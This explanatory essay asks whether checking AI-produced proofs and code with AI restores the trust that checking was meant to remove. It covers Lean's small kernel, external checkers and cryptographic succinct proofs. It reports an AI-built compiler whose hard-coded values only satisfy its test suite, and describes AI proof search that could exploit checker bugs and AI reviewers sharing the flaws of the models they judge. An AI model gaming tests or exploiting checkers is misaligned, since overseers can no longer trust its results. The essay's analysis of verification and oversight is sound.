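# Whether AI-assisted verification reintroduces the trust it was meant to remove

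## The problem of checking more work than people can read

AI-assisted verification is the use of AI systems to check work such as mathematical proofs, programs and scientific papers. AI systems now produce much of that work too. People check work so that they don't have to take its maker's word for it, so checking an AI model's work seems to remove the need to trust the model. It is less clear what the check achieves when the same model or another one does the checking. This question now matters in practice because AI systems produce more than people can read.

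### How much there is to check

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the next took two. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it. AI tools removed the limit. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

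On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active at once, a cap Boboris calls a "stopgap". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

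These moderators judge only whether a submission meets basic standards of scholarly interest. This takes far less time than refereeing a paper by following its argument line by line, but the moderators have still fallen behind. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on human bandwidth, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Avasthi accepts that the pressure is real, though, and notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. The two sides disagree about the remedy, but both accept that human reading time ran short.

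Software has the same problem. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the same figure in an article on the document Anthropic filed before listing its shares. According to the filing, each engineer also contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so an engineer who read every line then could not do so now.

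In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from about 1% early in the year. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report (Soni, 2026), adds that as of August AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research and was not fully autonomous in any part of it. Anthropic reached the 26% estimate by having its own models rate the work, so even the measure of how much AI does depends partly on AI judgement.

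In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it made more than a billion screening decisions, or over 370 a second. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. People could conceivably review the blocked actions but not the billion that went ahead, so anyone who relies on the screening relies on whatever software does it.

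People also read less when the output is usually good. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." (A diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes.) Karpathy later described a more cautious routine for code that matters, so the remark is weak evidence about how engineers treat critical software, but it does describe a temptation that grows with the volume of code.

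### Checking a sudoku

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with a few digits already printed in it. The solver fills the empty cells so that each row, each column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes and no ingenuity, because the checker only has to confirm that none of the 27 rows, columns and boxes repeats a digit and that the printed digits haven't changed. A program of about a dozen lines can do this, and the check is the same whether a champion, a child or an AI model filled in the grid.

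A *checker* is a program or person that takes a claim and accepts or rejects it. The *specification* is the formal statement of what has to hold, here the rules and the printed digits. The finished grid is a *certificate*, a record supplied with an answer that lets a simple program confirm the answer without redoing the search. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. A checker that only tested whether each row, column and box added up to 45 would not be sound, because nine fives also add up to 45. Soundness only rules out accepting false claims, so a checker that rejected every grid would also be sound.

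The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean. For the sudoku, it contains the dozen lines of code, the computer that runs them, and the judgement of whoever wrote down the rules and copied the printed digits from the newspaper. It does not contain the solver, so a person can accept a grid from a source they have no reason to trust, provided they trust a few much simpler things.

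Some claims need much longer certificates. A finished grid shows that the puzzle has a solution, but showing that it has only one requires a record that rules out every other way of filling the cells. For a claim such as "this experiment supports its conclusion", nobody knows how to write a certificate that a dozen lines of code could check.

Programs fall somewhere in between. De Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved that, for any input under about a gigabyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Testing can only try some of those inputs. A person still has to read the specification carefully, because the same property would hold for a pair of programs that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.

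### Checkers to inspect and checkers to believe

Lean's *kernel*, a small program described in the next section, accepts or rejects proofs. De Moura says such a program should be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit all of it. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), he says that to trust a result proved in Lean "you need to trust only the kernel", and that users can export a proof and run it through other checkers. Sceptics can inspect the kernel, as they can the sudoku program. They can also run it again on another computer and expect the same result, or write a rival program and compare the two.

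De Moura also wants the checker kept separate from the AI whose work it checks, and argues that a vendor supplying both would have a conflict of interest. As Lean's designer, de Moura has a stake in people adopting this arrangement. But the argument does not depend on Lean, and de Moura allows that a better system may replace it.

An *AI reviewer* is an AI model that judges a piece of work and reports errors, without providing a certificate that a simple program could check. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can tell from reading them whether its judgement is good. Running it again produces another opinion from the same source. People can test it on cases where they already know the answer and count how often it is right. A good record is a real reason to trust it, but only on new cases that resemble the old ones, and a user still has to trust its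 judgement of the case at hand.

How much people have to trust an AI reviewer depends on what it reports. If it reports that a program crashes when a certain list is empty, an engineer can check by running the program on an empty list. But a report of "no errors found" gives the engineer no specific case to test. The problem is worse with AI summarizers, because people read the summary instead of the original and can't tell from it what was left out.

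Small, fixed checkers can answer only a narrow range of questions. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journals judge whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct, and that Lean can't help with the first judgment. It can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, for example, but not whether that result is interesting. Most decisions arXiv's moderators have to make are closer to judging whether a paper is interesting than to checking a sum.

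A program can also pass a mechanical check that tests for the wrong thing. Anthropic used AI agents working in parallel to build a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000. According to de Moura, the compiler contains fixed values to satisfy its test suite, and it will not generalise. Anyone can rerun those tests and see them pass, but this does not show that the compiler will work correctly on other programs.

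### The regress

Suppose a company decides not to rely on any AI output until it has been checked, and then has an AI model do the checking. The model's verdict is also AI output, so under the company's rule it must be checked too. If another AI model checks it, that model's verdict must be checked as well, and adding more AI reviewers never ends the chain. Philosophers know a much older and more general form of this argument.

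In practice, every chain ends at a person who has examined the work, at a simple program that people have examined (as with the sudoku), or at an AI model's verdict that somebody accepts without checking further. A single project can contain all of these. For example, one AI model might write a proof that a kernel then checks, while a second model translates the theorem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean and a third writes the summary that the manager reads. The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the translation or the summary is faithful. A manager who has read only the summary is relying on AI for both.

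### What "reintroducing trust" could mean

People who say that AI-assisted checking brings trust back may mean quite different things. The mildest claim is that *some trust remains* after the check. This is true of the sudoku, and it was true of mathematics long before AI. The Simons Foundation's article describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they respect. De Moura's essay describes machine checking as leaving "no room for error", but anyone who follows the advice to trust only the kernel still has to trust the kernel.

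A more worrying claim is that *trust in the same AI, or one like it, remains*. This is plainly true if the only check on Claude's work is Claude's own opinion of it, but false for any step that a sound kernel checks. The strongest claim is that *as much trust remains as before*, so the checking has achieved nothing.

Suppose an AI model writes 100 programs, ten of them with a serious fault, and a second model reviews all 100 and catches six of the ten. Users now face four faulty programs instead of ten, so they need to trust the first model less than before, although they still rely on AI at both stages. Now suppose the reviewer had much the same training as the first model and overlooks the same things. Researchers call such errors *correlated*. In the worst case, the reviewer catches none of the ten. The review could even do harm. If a human engineer who used to catch seven of the ten stops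 reading the code because an AI model has approved it, the number of faulty programs that get through rises from three to ten.

So evidence that settles one of these claims can have little bearing on another. A single bug that lets a proof checker accept a false theorem is enough to show that some trust remains, but it shows almost nothing about how much. Finding out whether trust in a similar AI remains requires tracing who or what performed each step and checking whether models with similar training miss the same errors. Testing the claim that nothing has improved requires counting the errors that get through with and without the check, including any that get through because people have stopped looking.

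### Why alignment research raises the stakes

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers and companies plan to have AI systems do much of it, and AI already does some related work. Soni reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research done by AI itself. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

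In most fields, the flaws of an AI doing research are unrelated to what it studies. A model with bad intentions could still find a correct proof about prime numbers, and a kernel would confirm it. Alignment research often has to judge AI models themselves, for instance whether a new one will behave as intended once it has more freedom to act. If the model doing or reviewing the research shares a flaw with the model under study, that flaw may also affect the verdict. People would then be relying on the kind of system whose reliability they had set out to establish, and for most such verdicts nobody yet has a certificate that a small program could check.

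## How a small proof checker lets an untrusted AI be believed

For mathematical theorems, people do have such certificates. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the translation is 13 million lines long and took 11 days. Hales's own formal proof, of a conjecture about stacking spheres, took about 20 work-years. Reading the Fermat proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take five months. But nobody has to read it to find out whether its steps are valid, because a program of a few thousand lines can check them.

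### Finding a proof and checking one

As with the sudoku, the search is the hard part. Someone looking for a proof must choose at every step among endlessly many definitions, intermediate results and substitutions, and choosing well can take a gifted mathematician or a very capable AI model. A checker only compares the finished steps with a fixed list of rules.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A search for a proof that doesn't exist may therefore never end. But a program can always check whether a *given* text is a proof of a given statement. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, call the AI model a "statistical proposer" and the checker a "deductive verifier", and they prove that a better proposer doesn't change what the verdicts mean. If the verifier accepts, the statement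 has a proof, even if the proposer was only guessing. If the proposer gives up after a fixed number of tries, the statement may or may not have a proof. Any such proposer, however good, will give up on infinitely many provable statements.

The Equational Theories Project relied on this difference. Its participants took 4,694 short algebraic laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and asked whether each law implies each of the others (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, *The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). That made 22,028,942 questions, and no general method can decide questions of this kind. People and automated provers both supplied answers, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. In earlier online collaborations, human moderators reviewed each contribution, but they could not have reviewed 22 million statements, so Lean checked every proof in this project.

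### A certificate to check by hand

Let x and y be statements, each true or false. Lines 1 to 4 below set four conditions, and the claim is that no choice of values for x and y meets all of them. Lines 5 and 6 are the certificate.

| Line | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not-y | given |
| 3 | not-x or y | given |
| 4 | not-x or not-y | given |
| 5 | x | from 1 and 2 |
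| 6 | contradiction | from 5, 3 and 4 |

The checker needs only one rule. It assumes the new line is false and goes through the cited lines in order. If a cited line has only one alternative left, that alternative must be true. If it has none left, the assumption cannot hold, and the checker accepts the new line.

To check line 5, the checker supposes that x is false. Line 1 then requires y to be true. That rules out both options in line 2, x and not-y, so the checker accepts line 5. Line 6 contains no statement to suppose false, so the checker works only from the earlier lines. Line 5 makes x true, and line 3 then requires y to be true. That rules out both options in line 4, which shows that the four conditions contradict each other.

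Suppose the certificate had cited lines 1 and 3 for line 5. With x false, line 1 again gives y, but not-x already satisfies line 3, so the checker finds no contradiction and rejects the step, even though x follows from lines 1 and 2. A badly written certificate can therefore make the checker reject a true result, but not accept a false one.

With two statements, anyone could try all four combinations of true and false. With 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A solver can use any method to decide which new lines are worth deriving, including an AI model's predictions, and the checker applies the same rule to each line. The certificate may still be very long, so checking it can take a lot of computing time.

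### The path of a Lean proof

Lean's language can express more than these clauses can. Every expression in it has a *type*, which records what kind of thing the expression is. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, a program works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement.

Suppose an AI model has to prove that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold. It writes a source file containing the statement, followed by the name of a *tactic*, a small program that looks for proofs. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes how Lean processes the file. A parser turns the text into a tree of symbols. The *elaborator* then translates the tree into Lean's much simpler core language, expanding abbreviations and filling in what the source left out. As it does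 so, it runs the tactic, which has to return a *proof term*, an expression in the core language. Lean keeps the proof term but, as the course file *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo* points out, stores no trace of the tactic.

Here the proof term is a function that takes any proof h of "P and Q" and returns a pair, the second half of h followed by the first. The kernel works out the function's type from the inside out. The second half of h has type Q and the first half has type P, so the pair has type "Q and P" and the function has type "if P and Q, then Q and P". That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had left the halves in their original order, the kernel would have computed the type "P and Q" where the statement has "Q and P", and rejected the proof.

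Some expressions can make Lean's kernel run forever, although the Lean manual reports no known cases outside code designed to cause this. This does not threaten soundness, because the kernel accepts a proof only after it finishes checking it.

Lean saves accepted theorems in a compiled file. A separate program, the *exporter*, can write them out in the core language for an external checker that shares no code with Lean. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write such a checker, users don't need to trust the tactics. For an exported proof, they don't need to trust the parser, the elaborator or the exporter either. Nor do they need to trust the AI model that wrote the source. A fault in any of these can produce an invalid proof, which the checker rejects, or a valid proof of a different statement. The external checker therefore prints the statement it has checked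 so that the user can compare it with the one they wanted.

All of this assumes that the source file only tries to prove something. But Lean source can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, and that code could tamper with Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a series of increasingly strict checks.

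| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in this theorem and honest tactic bugs | Authors of imported libraries, and the axioms they use |
| List of axioms used | Catches gaps and added axioms anywhere the proof depends on | Honesty of the library authors |
| lean4checker, which runs the saved proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that slips in unchecked theorems | That nobody has corrupted the saved files, the computer or the meaning of the statement |
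| comparator, with an external checker | Catches actively malicious proofs and bugs that affect only some checkers | The logic, comparator, its sandbox, and that no one bug affects every checker |

To use comparator, the user first writes the theorem's statement in their own file. The tool builds the AI's proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no harm, then exports it and checks it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the AI proved the statement in the user's file. Every row of the table depends on the assumption that this statement means what the user thinks it means.

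### Two designs for a small trusted part

Lean combines ideas from two older designs. Robin Milner's LCF, a proof checker from 1972, introduced the *LCF design*, in which only the kernel can create theorems. "Theorem" is a type of data in the programming language, and only functions in the kernel can produce data of that type. Each function carries out one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns "B". Other code can call these functions in any order, but the language prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. HOL Light, a proof assistant that uses this design, has a kernel of only about 400 lines.

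An LCF system doesn't have to keep the steps of a proof, because the theorem's existence shows that the kernel accepted them. A sceptic who has only the finished theorem must rerun the whole development in the same system to check it, and must also trust the programming language to protect the theorem type.

The other design goes back to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn developed in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it stores each proof in a form that a simple, separate program can check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes Adam Chlipala, who explains that "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" when deciding whether to believe a proof. Lean meets the criterion by storing proof terms and, like LCF, it also sends every new theorem through its kernel. Stored proofs take up space, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics,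 fills 5.9 gigabytes when exported.

A small proof checker gives sceptics much less to inspect. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of source. The external checker nanoda has under 5,000 lines, which people can audit once and then rely on for every later proof, however many an AI model writes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write the proofs and no human ever reviews them. People rely instead on the kernel and the statements of the theorems.

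### Trading a small trusted base for speed

Some proofs include very long calculations, which a kernel performs slowly because it justifies each step by the rules of logic. Lean lets users instead run such a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accept the answer. In *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which settles how many multiplications a certain matrix calculation needs, using compiled programs made the checks 100 to 1,000 times faster. They still took about 478,000 processor-hours, or 55 years on a single processor.

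Relying on a compiled program adds the Lean compiler, the C compiler and a library for arithmetic to the trusted base. Lean does not check that the compiled program matches the definition in the proof. In a small demonstration in the paper, a program compiled from an outdated definition led Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Mathlib does not accept proofs that use this shortcut. The paper describes a second proof in which the kernel does every calculation.

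When a proof relies on a calculation run outside the kernel, Lean records this in its list of axioms, so a careful author can tell readers what they are relying on. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) does this for 25 such calculations. Its readers have to trust the kernel, the compiler, two results from earlier literature, and a main statement that uses four short definitions. They don't have to trust the Python programs or data behind the proof, or the person or AI that wrote the Lean code.

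### Why several checkers are better than one

A kernel is still a program, and people have found soundness bugs in kernels. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) notes that a second, separately written checker protects users against a mistake that only one programmer made. The de Bruijn criterion makes this second check easy. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers for Lean, checking all of Mathlib takes 33.7 minutes of processor time with the official kernel and 16.0 with nanoda, a separately written checker.

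In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers in the arena, three of them complete. By late November the arena had 36 entries, written in languages including C++, Haskell and COBOL, though some were variants of one program. The arena runs each entry on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel gets all of them right, but a few other entries accept invalid proofs.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the failure rates multiply, and both checkers accept only one faulty proof in a million. But if half of each checker's mistakes come from the same misunderstanding, which both programmers took from the same manual, then both accept at least one faulty proof in 2,000, which is 500 times as many. A different author or programming language does not guarantee independence. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024)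 presents a checker of the same name written in Lean, while the official kernel is written in C++. But according to the arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"*, the checker derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

The calculation also assumes that faulty proofs turn up by accident. An AI model that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is, in effect, searching for whatever gets past all the checkers. Even if the checkers share no bugs, it may still succeed, because a single proof can exploit a different bug in each one. A researcher demonstrated this in July 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Extra checkers still make the search harder, but multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the remaining risk.

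### Belief in the axioms

Even a perfect kernel only applies the rules of its logic, and those rules could be faulty. A logical system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so even a correct kernel for it would accept a proof of any claim. In 1901, Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer implies the other, and this contradiction can be derived in the system Gottlob Frege had designed as a foundation for arithmetic.

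Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem (1931) that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system could also prove its own consistency.

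Logicians can still prove *relative consistency*, which means that one system is consistent if another is. Hales points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates in both directions between type theory, the family of systems that includes Lean's logic, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. To translate one version of type theory into set theory, Werner adds to ZFC the assumption that certain infinite sets exist, which are so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. The translation would turn any contradiction in that version of type theory into a contradiction in the extended set theory. So anyone who believes that the extended set theory is consistent should believe the same of that version of type theory.

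Mario Carneiro proved a result of this kind for an earlier version of Lean in 2019, but his proof doesn't apply directly to the current version, Lean 4. Even an up-to-date proof would rest on set theory, which mathematicians believe is consistent partly because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. A verified checker has the same limit, because the proof that it is sound also relies on some system.

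The remaining trust in the axioms differs from trust in an AI model. Mathematicians relied on these axioms long before such models existed, and nothing a model writes in a proof can make them inconsistent. But if they are already inconsistent, a capable model might find the contradiction before people do, and could then prove any statement.

### A proof and the world

An accepted proof shows that a statement follows from axioms and definitions. Lean could confirm that a bridge holds 40 tonnes if each of its four beams holds ten and they share the load equally, but it could not confirm that the steel beams on the site hold ten tonnes each. Kang and Kim make the same point about learning from data, where a checker can establish that a conclusion follows from the recorded measurements, but not that the record represents the world correctly.

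A Lean proof about a program covers only the program as Lean's logic defines it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that to rely on the running version, users also have to trust the compilers that turn the program into machine code, the operating system and the hardware.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes an attempt to extend the checking down to the chip. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the first design files. Other steps compare descriptions of the circuit in different formats, and no public tool could translate the general form of one of those formats into Lean. For those steps, the project uses solvers that search for an input on which two circuits would behave differently. Three AI agents built the three checkers in this chain, and the checkers disagreed twice before the project reconciled them. Even a complete chain of this kind ends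 at a description of a circuit, which a factory still has to make into a chip.

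## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly

Lean's kernel can confirm that a program would give the right answer if run as written, but not that any particular computer ran it that way. For example, a reader who doubts that the long compiled checks behind the 3x3 matrix result ran properly has to repeat them or trust whoever ran them. With methods cryptographers have developed, whoever runs a long computation can instead attach a proof that it ran as stated, and others can check the proof in a small fraction of the time the computation took.

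### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in schools takes n³ multiplications. In 1979, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a claimed product. Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and suppose someone claims that AB is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50.

The checker picks a vector r by setting each entry to 0 or 1 at random. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. Here r can be only one of four vectors.

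| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

A correct product always passes, and at least half of the vectors expose an incorrect one, whatever the size of the matrix. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other entries of r held fixed, switching the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by a nonzero amount. That entry can't be zero for both vectors, so at least one of them exposes the error.

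Raskhodnikova (2022) explains in *Randomness in Computing* that each trial needs three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, and that k trials miss an error with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 10,000, 20 trials take 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion, and the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

Unlike Lean's kernel, this checker can accept a false claim, though only with a small probability that the user chooses. That bound assumes that nobody can predict r. Someone who knew that the checker would pick (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C undetected.

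### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* makes a claim and answers questions from a *verifier*, a checker that chooses its questions at random. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always get a true claim accepted. *Soundness* here means that no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted with a probability above some small number, the *soundness error*. The verifier must also do less work than the honest prover, because otherwise it could do the computation itself.

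Many interactive proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It checks a claimed sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs where every variable is 0 or 1. Take g(x, y) = 3x² + 2xy + y. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 11.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 6x² + 2x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10, which would expose the lie. The prover instead sends 6x² + 3x + 1, whose values add up to 11.
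2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 166 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 166. The true sum is 161.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The true answer is 11y + 75, but the prover sends 16y + 75, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 166.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 8. The prover's polynomial gives 203. The verifier works out g(5, 8) itself, gets 163, and rejects the claim.

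The false claim passes only if one of the random numbers falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. The verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree than g allows. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points and two different straight lines at no more than one, so the prover's chance of success is at most 3 in 1,000. Real systems choose from far more numbers, which makes the chance negligible.

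Adding four numbers directly would have been easier, but with 50 variables the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, and the verifier needs only 50 rounds and one evaluation of g.

Sum-check also applies to logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x and "x and y" becomes xy. A list of conditions then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when all of them hold and 0 otherwise, and its sum counts the solutions. The four conditions in the previous section contradict each other, so their sum is 0. A list of 300 statements might need an enormously long certificate of the kind shown there, whereas sum-check would take 300 rounds.

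Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Interactive proofs can't go beyond this class, because a computer with that much memory can work out how well the best possible prover would do. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE.

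An honest prover in Shamir's construction might have to compute for longer than the age of the universe. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now known as GKR, for practical computations. It represents the computation as a *circuit*, a stack of layers with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each entry above the input is the sum or product of two entries in the layer below.

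The prover begins by stating the output. The verifier treats each layer of the circuit as a table of values of a polynomial. The polynomial's value at a random point is a large sum over entries in the layer below. Sum-check turns a claim about this sum into a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at a random point. Repeating this moves the claim down one layer at a time until it concerns only the input, which the verifier has, so it can check the claim itself. For 100 layers of a million entries each, the verifier needs roughly 4,000 short rounds and one pass over the input, instead of 100 million operations. According to Amit and colleagues, the result covers circuits with a regular structure and relatively few layers for their size.

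### From a conversation to a short proof

An interactive proof only convinces whoever asked the questions. Someone who reads the record later can't tell whether the prover knew them in advance.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for a conversation between prover and verifier. Their method uses a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short string that looks random. The prover obtains each question by hashing everything exchanged so far, and any reader can repeat the hashing to check the questions. In Freivalds's test, r would come from a hash of A, B and C, so a forger who changed C would get a new r that they could not predict.

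However, the forger could keep trying different versions of C. With the 20 trials described above, a false product would pass the check after about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly if the matrices are small. Designers therefore aim for a soundness error so small that a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a level called 128-bit security.

The verifier would still have to read the whole input, which may be very long or secret. A *commitment* solves this by fixing the data with a short string. In one kind, a Merkle tree, the prover hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash is left. To reveal one value out of a billion, the prover supplies it and the 30 hashes needed to recompute the top hash. If the prover had changed the value after committing to it, the top hash would come out different.

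Combining these methods produces a *succinct proof*, a short proof that a long computation ran as stated. Most are SNARKs, or "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". They are called "arguments" because they protect only against provers with limited computing power. One type, STARKs, uses hash functions for its commitments and needs no secret values for setup. Many of these systems can also keep the prover's data secret, a property called *zero knowledge*. "ZK" has become a general label, even for blockchain systems where, as Firsov and Livshits note in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, secrecy is not essential.

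Succinct proofs are already fast to produce for ordinary programs. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, runs a program written in a normal language such as Rust and proves that it ran correctly. The blockchain Ethereum plans to use zkVMs so that its participants don't all have to repeat every transaction. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reports that the time to prove a block of transactions fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within months, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds.

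### What a succinct proof leaves to trust

A user has to trust the verifier program, but not the prover or the prover's computer. Firsov and Livshits list four verifiers that were in use on blockchains, with between 948 and 1,835 lines of code each. They are much shorter than nanoda, the external checker for Lean, but most of their code is in a low-level language that is hard to read. In November 2023, auditors found that the shortest, Linea's, had a critical fault that would have let forged proofs through. Firsov and Livshits propose proving such verifiers correct with a proof assistant, since a system that accepts proofs from strangers has no other protection against forged ones.

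Users also rely on *hardness assumptions*, beliefs that certain problems, such as finding two pieces of data with the same hash, take too long for anyone to solve. Some SNARKs rely instead on elliptic-curve problems, which a large quantum computer could solve. As with Lean's axioms, the danger is that a capable AI model finds a flaw before people do.

Some SNARKs need public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number can forge proofs. In a *setup ceremony*, several people each contribute part of the secret and then destroy their part. The result is safe as long as at least one of them destroys it. Six people took part in the 2016 ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash, and its users had to trust that at least one of the six had destroyed their part without leaking it.

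The circuit is also part of the trusted base. It has the same role as the formal statement in Lean, because the proof establishes only that the computation met the circuit's conditions.

### What it costs to prove the output of a neural network

zkML applies succinct proofs to machine learning. A company commits to the weights of a model, the numbers adjusted in training, and proves that a model with those weights produced a stated output from a stated input. As *zkComposer* (2026) points out, users could rerun the model to check the output if they had the weights, but zkML lets the company keep the weights secret.

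The table gives recent figures. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) collect results from other groups, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an existing system called zkLLM, and *NanoZK* (2026) measures its own system. "7B" means seven billion weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Computation proved | Proving time | Verification time | Source |
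|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million weights | 2.2 s per image | – | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token | – | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 s per token | – | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, entire run | 388 s | 2.36 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
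| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, one pass | 803 s, plus 986 s for commitments | – | *DiFR* |
| NanoZK | One component of a small language model | about 6 s | 0.02 s | *NanoZK* |

These systems ran on different machines and proved different amounts of work, so the table is not a ranking. It does show that a proof takes little compute to check but a long time to produce. None of the figures is for a leading 2026 model, and the Llama 2 models date from 2023.

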